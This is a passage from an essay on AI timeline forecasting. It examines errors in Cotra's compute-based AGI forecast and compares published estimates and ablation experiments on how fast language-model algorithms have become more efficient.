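Alexander concludes that they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Applied to a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, the formula gives:

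12 / log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years and 12 / log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

From 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032.

However, Alexander gives 3.6 both as the growth that the two forecasters expected in effective compute and as the growth that Epoch AI found in physical compute alone. This could be a coincidence. If the forecasters expected algorithms to contribute a factor of 1.3, they expected physical compute to grow by a factor of about 2.8, somewhat below the actual 3.6. The table uses these figures to separate the two errors.

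| Which forecasts are replaced by the actual figures | Physical compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly growth | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years to close 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Physical compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

On these figures, Alexander is right that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would have been nearly enough by itself. But an expected growth rate of 3.6 leads to a median of 2042, not the 2050 that Cotra published. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and Crox gives the same figure for Davidson's original model. The 3.6 rate can apply only to the early 2020s, when Cotra expected spending to rise fastest.

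How much each error matters depends on which of Cotra's assumptions we start from. If we start from her later ones, replacing only the algorithmic forecast shortens the wait from about 30 years to 16, and replacing only the forecast for physical compute shortens it to 18. The two errors are then about equally serious. It's too early to say which comparison is fairer, because most of the years after 2025 are still to come.

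Physical compute contributed slightly more than algorithms to the 10.7-fold yearly growth, accounting for about 54 percent on a logarithmic scale, compared with 46 percent for algorithms. The algorithmic forecast had a large error because forecasters had paid less attention to algorithms.

Alexander reports that Crox's recalculation with the newer growth figures brings AGI forward to 2030, but Crox also changed a second input. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy in Davidson's model from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this percentage was hard to support with data and that the second change was more debatable. So about half of the shift to 2030 came from a new guess about how much compute AGI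 requires, rather than from the newer growth figures.

### Why the algorithmic forecast was too low

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Cotra wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on the other three.

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They started with AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognises what is in a photograph, and rebuilt the best openly available programs of the following years. They trained each one until it was as accurate as AlexNet and recorded how much compute that took. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over the seven years, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

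Other evidence pointed to a similar pace. On the same hardware, the time commercial programs took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. A 2013 study by Katja Grace covered six other areas of computing. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, thought its results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time from the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had found to between two and three years, because she thought their result might be too optimistic for transformative AI. Large groups of researchers had competed directly on image recognition, which had a clear score. Nobody could compete like that to reduce the computing power needed for transformative AI, since nobody had built it. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that this left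 "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the rate in the other direction.

Cotra's adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving time of 16 months means a yearly multiplier of about 1.7. Using that figure unchanged would have closed a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3, measured in logarithms. The rest of the error came from relying on AlexNet. Alexander writes that later research found measured progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. By 2019, researchers had found most of the big reductions in the computing power needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, but there was still plenty of room to improve at the frontier.

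Even the accepted multiplier of 3 may be revised. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves 16- to 60-fold a year for models catching up with an earlier frontier.

### Could a new paradigm overturn the calculation?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't believe anyone could use the brain or evolution to estimate how much compute an AI would need. He also expected a new paradigm, like McCarthy's stroke of genius, that no efficiency multiplier could represent. Similarly, nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but by 1920 people could. Cotra had considered breakthroughs that take a problem from "impossible" to "broadly feasible", but her yearly rate covered only steady improvement.

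Yudkowsky also argued that the possibility of a new paradigm should make the forecast earlier. If current methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, people would spend three decades trying hard to find something better. AGI would therefore come before 2050, either because current methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because somebody replaced them. This fits Cotra's own description of the brute-force date as a soft upper limit.

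Alexander replies that the new paradigm had not arrived by February 2026. Models had kept improving smoothly and measurably as compute increased. The one important change he identifies since 2020 came around 2024, when companies began having models work through problems at length before answering. He thinks this change was too small to be the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. In Alexander's view, Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error, but his explanation for it has so far been wrong.

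A reply to Alexander, posted on the forum LessWrong three days later, disputes this. It notes that each earlier generation of GPT used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, whereas GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much as GPT-4. Progress nevertheless sped up, and the reply attributes much of that to longer reasoning. A reader objected that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace many orders of magnitude of training compute.

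The answer is right that training compute is no longer enough to predict what a model can do. Cotra's formula has no term for the compute a model uses when it responds to a question, and a forecaster who looked only at the size of GPT-5's training run would have expected a less capable model. But longer reasoning is a poor example of a breakthrough that can't be measured, because developers can compare its cost with the cost of getting the same result from a larger model, at least on tasks that both can do. It is stronger evidence that the formula needs another input than that such formulas can't work.

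### When one or two guesses decide the result

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report rested mostly on one assumption, that Moore's law (the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years) would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any method of building AGI becomes affordable, however wasteful. Alexander replies that this was one of many background assumptions, and that AGI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails.

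Nostalgebraist made a better point in passing, which was that Cotra "spent time on the wrong things". She based her algorithmic forecast on one paper about image recognition and devoted much more effort to the anchors, which turned out to matter less. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor changes the average requirement by a factor of about two, which shifts the forecast by seven or eight months at 3.6-fold annual growth. Changing the algorithmic multiplier from 1.3 to 3 shifts it by nine years.

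A formal test could have revealed this in advance. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra had entered the halving times for price and algorithms as single fixed values instead of ranges that could change over time. He thought this made the model overconfident, and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive as early as the typical forecaster now expects. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to routinely test the assumptions of influential compute models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as Crox did.

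Supporters answer the complaint about guessed inputs by saying that anyone who disagrees with a number can replace it and see how the date changes. A review beneath *Draft report on AI timelines* compares the framework to a climate model and calls it the best starting point for any discussion of timelines. Being able to change the inputs is an advantage over a bare prediction, and it let Crox find the error. But the framework can't produce a date until somebody supplies the guesses. One reader of Alexander's 2026 article suspected that if Cotra had chosen a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted another input to keep the result sounding reasonable. There is no evidence that she adjusted inputs for this reason, though Alexander notes that her smaller errors were all in the same direction.

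The LessWrong answer goes further, arguing that guesses like these should not be averaged at all. Rough estimates often work because the errors partly cancel. If you multiply five numbers that are each off by about a factor of two, in random directions, the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this works only when each guess is roughly right. The answer treats the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's guesses were not, since the amount of computation in worms has no obvious connection with how people evolved intelligence.

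Alexander's defence is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. His arithmetic holds up, because dropping the evolution anchor would bring the date forward by less than a year and a half at 3.6-fold growth, but this doesn't show that the middle anchors are right. He also argues that we can already rule out the short-horizon anchor because AI now completes tasks that take people hours. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed during training to tell whether a change to the network helped, not the length of task the trained network can do. If a model trained mostly on quick feedback can finish a day's work, that makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

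According to the answer, Yudkowsky was right and Cotra was wrong, and Alexander agrees that her date was about twenty years too late. Both judgments compare her forecast with current expectations, since nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive. The anchors are easier to test. At 10.7-fold annual growth from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP, the largest training runs passed the lifetime anchor in about 2025. They would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2029, the medium in 2031, the long in 2034 and evolution's 10⁴¹ in about 2037. Crox doubts that growth can continue this fast beyond about 2030, because each leading company would then have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for the next generation of models.

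## Measuring algorithmic progress from published models

If companies cannot keep multiplying their compute after about 2030, the date of AGI will depend even more on how fast methods improve. Cotra and Davidson got this input most wrong. The usual replacement for their figure, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, comes from a 2024 study of language models. Later estimates vary widely.

All of these estimates are observational. Researchers work out how much of the improvement in already published models came from better methods. For each model, they need its training compute, a measure of its ability and its release date. Companies often keep training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it, and many important models are missing from the data.

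### Tracking the cost of a fixed ability

The simplest method is to pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. A researcher lists the models that have reached that level, keeps each one that used less compute than every model before it, and plots their compute against their release dates. If the lowest compute drops from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, the rate of progress is 10× per year. Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study worked the same way, except that they trained the models themselves.

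Aaron Scher's analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied this to language models from 2023 to 2025. He measured ability with an index that averages ten benchmarks and fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index. By these fits, the compute required to reach a score of 20 fell about 9-fold a year, compared with 210-fold for a score of 25, about 30,000-fold for 45, and twofold for 50.

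The median slope was 16×. The weighted average of the same slopes, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57×. The average is higher mainly because of the extreme result at level 45. Without that level, it would be about 25×.

xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute, was the first model to reach 45, in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. As Scher points out, nobody had made methods ten times better in a week. But the slope stays above 3,000× even without Grok 3, so one inefficient model doesn't fully explain it. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the 2024 study, gives a more absurd case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

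Scher's own estimate is 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×. One reader called his method unreliable but still forecast a 13-fold fall for the following year.

Scher also compared two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later and outperformed the first with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of roughly 40× a year. However, the newer model cost more to run because it reasoned at length before answering. Counting only training compute treats the whole reduction as progress, even though some of the cost had moved to inference.

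Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly others can match an ability with less compute once somebody has reached it. A forecast of AGI depends on how fast better methods are reducing the compute needed for an ability that nobody has reached yet. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of the compute, but somebody had to train the larger model first. Nobody has an AGI to copy, so distillation may greatly reduce the compute needed for the second AGI without making the first arrive much sooner.

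### Fitting a statistical model

The alternative is to write down an equation that relates ability to compute and date, then find the numbers that best fit the data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in two standard collections of text, and used this equation:

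L = E + A/(N × q₁)^α + B/(D × q₂)^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is how many adjustable numbers the network has, and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain even with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The two q terms represent the quality of the methods. In the equation, they grow at a constant yearly rate. Doubling q₂ improves the model as much as doubling the amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

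Ho and his co-authors found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which is close to 3× a year. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the overall improvement than better methods did. Their original 95 percent interval, 5 to 14 months, is equivalent to 1.8× to 5.3× a year. A later calculation with updated data kept the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

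Text prediction is a narrow measure of ability, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They then assumed that

ability = k × log(compute) + b

where k is how much ability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so methods were saving compute at a rate of

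e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6× a year

The estimate of k is based on only 12 models, from three of Meta's LLaMA families. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives an estimate of 4× for algorithmic progress, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20×. Extra compute raised ability less in the LLaMA 3.1 family, so more of the industry's progress is attributed to better methods. Ho summarises the interval as 2× to 50×, although the paper puts the lower end at 1×, which would mean no progress. When the same researchers tracked the compute needed to reach fixed levels of ability, as Scher did, they got a median of 10× and a range from 2× to 400×.

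*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a measure closer to real work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times as much training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Time horizons across the industry had grown faster than compute alone could explain, and the remainder implied algorithmic progress of about 3.5× a year, with a 95 percent interval from 2× to 37×. (Ho rounds this to 3×, and 2× to 40×.) The result again depends on very few models, since only those two families isolate the effect of compute.

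### What prices show

Companies that keep their training compute secret still publish what they charge for their models, so prices offer another way to measure progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

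Some of the fall in prices came from cheaper chips and some from competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and his co-authors looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than the computing costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3× a year from better methods. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance. Before those adjustments, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on the science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

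This measures inference, so it cannot be put directly into a formula for training compute. It matters more for definitions of AGI that include cost. If the first system able to do every task cost a hundred times as much as human workers, and that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, the system would take another two or three years to qualify as HLMI. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are bigger and reason for longer.

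The table puts the estimates together with Ho's overall judgement from February 2026.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training a model to predict text equally well | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%) |
| MIRI | Training a model to match an earlier benchmark average | 16× (median) or 57× (weighted mean) | 2×–200× (80%, around Scher's own estimate of 20×) |
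| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training a model to the same combined benchmark score | 6× | 2×–50× (95%, across model families) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training a model to complete tasks of the same length | 3.5× | 2×–37× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model that gets the same score | About 3× | 1.5×–6.8× (90%, science test) |
| Epoch AI (Ho's judgement) | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) |

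The interval for prices comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also cites a finding that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months, a 2.5× improvement per year. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, with half the weight on prices, and also got about 2.5× per year. One of the four counts only savings that are the same in small and large training runs, which lowers the pooled estimate.

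### Why the estimates disagree

Several of the central estimates are close to 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, notes that the 2024 study and the price study agree closely with each other and with a guess of "maybe ~4x/year" by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2024 study is about training models to predict text and the price study is about running finished models. Both could be right without measuring the total rate.

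The 2024 study leaves out post-training, the later stage where developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools or reason through problems. Most of the other studies capture some of its benefits but little of the compute it uses, because companies publish almost nothing about that. Ho lists individual post-training methods that each improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would, and early reasoning models gained about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally estimated post-training progress at 3× a year, without giving its reasoning. If that is right and earlier training also improves 3× a year, the total is 9×, close to Ho's 10×.

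Benchmarks cause errors too. The best models reach the top of a typical test within a year or two, so no single test can measure progress over a decade. Combining many tests solves that problem but assumes a single number can describe a model's ability. Developers also tune their models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data, so newer models may look more efficient than they are at ordinary work. Scher's index gives heavy weight to tasks such as operating software tools, which almost nobody was training models to do two years earlier, so older models score badly partly because they weren't trained for those tasks.

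The most damaging criticism is that the 2024 equation treats every laboratory in a given year as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this can bias the estimated rate of progress. Suppose a laboratory with excellent methods collects less data than its rivals because it is already ahead. The models with the most data will then tend to come from weaker laboratories, so the equation will underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the industry's progress to better methods. If the best laboratories also use the most data, it will attribute too little to better methods. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45 percent a year could appear as 93 percent or as 16.5 percent.

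Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. In controlled experiments that change only the amount of data, the exponent β is about 0.37, but the 2024 study's fit gave about 0.04. Researchers divide by β to get the rate of progress, measured as the logarithm of the yearly gain, so if β is nine times too small, the rate is nine times too large. Correcting for this would reduce a yearly gain of 3× to the ninth root of 3, or about 1.13×.

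That would be extraordinarily slow. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown suggested that a doubling every five years, or 1.15× a year, would be a clear sign that progress had slowed. Ho calls Whitfill's objection to his work "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". But Whitfill presents the factor of nine only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, including model size.

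Other evidence makes 1.13× hard to believe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored much higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies gains of 2× to 5× a year. At 1.13× a year, methods would have become less than twice as efficient over those five years. This comparison is also imperfect, because gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model. But three months after his criticism, Whitfill co-wrote the time-horizon study, which found 3.5× by comparing models that shared the same methods. His general warning still applies to almost every observational study, but the factor of nine seems to come from a problem with one equation.

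Ho's judgement of 10× is therefore reasonable for total progress, though it is partly a guess about post-training. He says his estimate might change from day to day, and his 80 percent interval for the true rate runs from 2× to 50×.

### From rates to years

A 25-fold disagreement about the yearly rate affects the estimated date of AGI less than it might seem, because the formula for years to AGI uses the logarithm of the rate. If AGI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest model, the gap is six orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to close.

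| Yearly gain from algorithms | Compute grows 5× a year | Compute grows 3.6× a year | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13× (Whitfill's first-pass correction) | 8 years | 10 years | 113 years |
| 2× (low end of Ho's interval) | 6 years | 7 years | 20 years |
| 3× | 5 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 10× (Ho's central estimate) | 3.5 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 50× (high end of Ho's interval) | 2.5 years | 3 years | 3.5 years |

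The 3.6× column uses the growth rate from Alexander's comparison. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives 5× a year for leading language models since 2020. At 3.6×, the two ends of Ho's interval are about four years apart. If compute stops growing, they are more than sixteen years apart, so the rate of algorithmic progress matters most if companies run out of money or electricity.

The last column is probably too optimistic, because it assumes methods would improve just as fast without more compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and in the model by Whitfill and his co-authors, algorithmic progress eventually stops if the compute for experiments stops growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured gain may disappear if training runs stay the same size.

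Forecasters often choose a cautious rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites yearly growth of 1.5× from better hardware, about 2.5× from investment and 6× from algorithms. These multiply to about 22.5× a year, which would close the gap in about four and a half years. The paper instead uses a conservative 10×, which would take six years. If hardware and investment still grow at the cited rates, algorithms contribute only about 2.7× of that 10×.

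None of this produces a range close to McCarthy's hundredfold one. Going from one end of Ho's interval to the other changes the wait by a factor of less than three if compute grows 3.6× a year, and less than six if compute doesn't grow. For a gap of six orders of magnitude to take 500 years to close, effective compute would have to grow by less than 3 percent a year, far below any of these estimates even with no growth in compute.

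A larger gap in required compute doesn't produce a forecast of centuries either. If compute grows 3.6× a year and algorithms improve 10× a year, the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors add only about eight years. Such a forecast requires growth to stop almost completely, or AGI to depend on a missing discovery of the kind McCarthy had in mind.

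## Experiments on where algorithmic gains come from

To learn which changes made AI more efficient, researchers have to train models themselves and alter one thing at a time. Hans Gundlach and six colleagues, most of them at MIT, did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they released in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They wanted to explain the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 study of published language models.

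### What the small improvements add up to

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a working system, or replace it with an older one, and measure how much worse the system gets. Gundlach's team began with a tiny modern language model of 3.6 million adjustable numbers. They swapped in older components one at a time and recorded how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

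Most of the newer components saved little compute. A better way of encoding word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer rule for how each unit responds to its inputs cut it by a factor of 1.17. AdamW, a procedure for adjusting the network during training, cut it by a factor of 1.67 compared with an older procedure. Moving the step that rescales the network's internal signals gave the largest saving, a factor of 1.87.

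Multiplying all the separate savings, including the switch from an older type of network, gives a predicted 21.7-fold reduction in compute from the older model to the modern one. When the team trained both, the reduction was only 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Measuring an improvement by putting the old part back into a new system therefore exaggerates how much the improvement was worth. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from a list of published improvements will make the same mistake.

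The team then added rough figures from other research for three improvements they had not tested: better datasets, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parts for each word. That brought the total to about 76×, still 290 times too small to explain the overall gain.

### Two changes that pay off more at scale

The older type of network, the LSTM (long short-term memory), was the standard choice for language before 2017. It reads text in order and keeps a running summary, so a detail from the first sentence must survive hundreds of updates to be useful in the last. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares each word directly with all the earlier ones. During training, it can also process every word of a text at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

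Gundlach's team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach the weakest level of performance the team compared, and 29 times as much to reach the strongest.

The gap grows because the two networks improve at different rates. Some prediction error is unavoidable, and the rest falls as a power of compute, C. The exponent was −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. For equal performance, this gives

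LSTM compute / Transformer compute ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

where C is the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4, even if nobody invents anything new. By contrast, a Transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of −0.089, close to the modern one, so the later components helped about equally at every size tested.

The other change that helps more at larger scale was a correction to how developers divide compute between network size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use most of any extra compute for bigger networks. In 2022, a DeepMind team found that network size and training text should grow at the same pace, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's rule gives a network 29 times bigger and 3.5 times more text, whereas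 the Chinchilla rule multiplies both by ten. By the formula Gundlach's team derived, switching to the Chinchilla rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 for a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but about 7 at 10²³.

The team extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023.

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
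|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows make up 88 percent of the gain. The total is equivalent to 2.1× a year and leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The team thinks this gap could come from better data, small innovations they missed or errors in their exponents.

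### Why the rate depends on the starting point

If some methods save more compute at larger scales, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes nothing except the compute, which grows at the usual pace. Its methods improve by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but by zero when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as that baseline. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes what the company's researchers achieved.

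Ho and colleagues assumed in 2025 that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, and left testing this assumption to future work. If it is wrong, their estimate of algorithmic progress includes gains that came partly from bigger training runs.

One way to avoid the problem is to fix the model's size. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach analysed a public competition in which programmers train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed prediction error as fast as they can, using the same data and eight chips. The records imply that the compute required fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6× a year. His team's experiments imply nearly the same rate, 1.58× a year, for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP.

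The match is weaker over the years both sources cover. From 2019 to 2023, the experiments account for a gain of only 2.9×, while a steady 1.6× a year would give 6.8×. Gundlach suspects that some of the winning tricks work only on small models and that his team missed some real innovations.

Steven Byrnes, a writer on AI safety who says he has never trained a language model, reached a similar conclusion by another route. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning method since 2018, apart from the Transformer and its proper tuning, come to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, he looked at nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the price fell 600-fold. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, software tuned to the chips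 2.5× and better data 8×. He picked these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

### How far the results stretch

The main weakness of the scaling experiments is that they were small. The final runs took three days on eight graphics chips, and the LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. To reach the scale of 2023's training runs, the team had to extend their curves by a factor of more than 100,000. An earlier version extended them to 10²³ FLOP, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI described as "heroically extrapolating". He also pointed out that the rate at which the Transformer's advantage grows might change with scale.

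A small error in the exponents changes the total gain a great deal over that distance. If the difference between the exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485× to 35,860×, even with the curves made to match a result the team had measured. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave a total of 6,930× for the same years, about twice the revised figure.

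The yearly rate varies much less than the total. Spread over 11 years, 485× is about 1.8× a year and 35,860× is 2.6×. The change from 6,930× to 3,360× lowers the rate only from 2.2× to 2.1×. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale therefore matters more to a forecaster than the size of the total.

That finding depends on a fair comparison with LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models to compare Transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM. Their runs used up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, and the xLSTM reached a lower prediction error than the Transformer for the same compute. Gundlach's team deliberately used an LSTM of the kind available before 2017, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. But it suggests that if nobody had invented the Transformer, researchers might have got much of the same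 benefit by improving the LSTM.

A forum commenter objects in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* that Gundlach's team tested six innovations when the field has produced more than forty. The team replied that many of those came after mid-2023, when their study ends. The commenter credits one newer method, the optimizer Muon, with a saving of about 2×. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) reports smaller gains from careful tests of ten optimizers, and those gains shrank as models grew. The fastest optimizers, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

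On the other hand, Gundlach's team may have understated how much scale matters, because it assumed that mixture-of-experts networks always save 2× in compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), based on more than 300 trained models, found that the saving grows with compute and exceeds 7× for a model with 17.5 billion parameters. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the team's total to about 12,000× and the scale-dependent share from 88 to 97 percent.

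### Which advances need large computers

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already divided advances into those that help at any scale and those that mainly help large models. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduced the compute needed by 20× to 50×, mixture-of-experts by 7× to 11×, and sparse attention, which compares each word with only some of the earlier ones, by about 5× to 7×. They judged that all three mainly help large models. For two advances that help at any scale, they estimated a reduction of about 1.7× each.

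They then tested several methods on two small models, with 50 million and 110 million parameters. A figure below 1 in the table means the method wasted compute.

| Method | Saving in the smaller model | Saving in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods expected to help at any scale, combined | 3.5× | 1.8× |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 0.52× | 0.96× |

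The last two rows fit the theory, since both methods did better in the larger model. But neither beat the ordinary version, so the experiment shows only that their disadvantage disappeared in the larger model. The evidence for large gains at scale still comes from other papers. The first row fits less well, because methods that supposedly help equally at any scale lost about half their benefit when the model roughly doubled in size.

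In a guest article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), co-author Henry Josephson attributes "perhaps ~99%" of the historical gain to advances that need large compute, but he doesn't give the calculation. If we multiply the study's own estimates and compare logarithms, the share is 86 to 89 percent, a range that includes the 88 percent from Gundlach's team.

An advance that helps at large scale can take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading models. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern chips. The basic Transformer of 2017 took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, and it matched or beat a translation system that had used 23 times as much.

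So hardware determined how much the Transformer would eventually help, but it did not delay the Transformer's discovery. The Chinchilla correction is a better example of a discovery that had to wait for hardware. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the mistake it corrected made almost no difference, and Byrnes notes that finding the mistake required a series of very large training runs.

Tom Davidson, who built the models of discovery and computing power described earlier, objects that researchers can often use small experiments to predict what will work in large ones. Josephson accepts this but replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of top chips, far more than most researchers could use a few years ago. Both points suggest that compute for experiments matters, even if discoveries don't require the largest training runs.

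### The case that most of the gain is better data

None of these experiments varied the training data. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that they therefore leave out the largest source of improvement. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, much of it written by other models to teach the skills that benchmarks test.

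He admitted that he had little hard evidence and proposed training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change matters more. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran that experiment for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took one public model design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. On a set of ten fairly easy tests, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while improvements in design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

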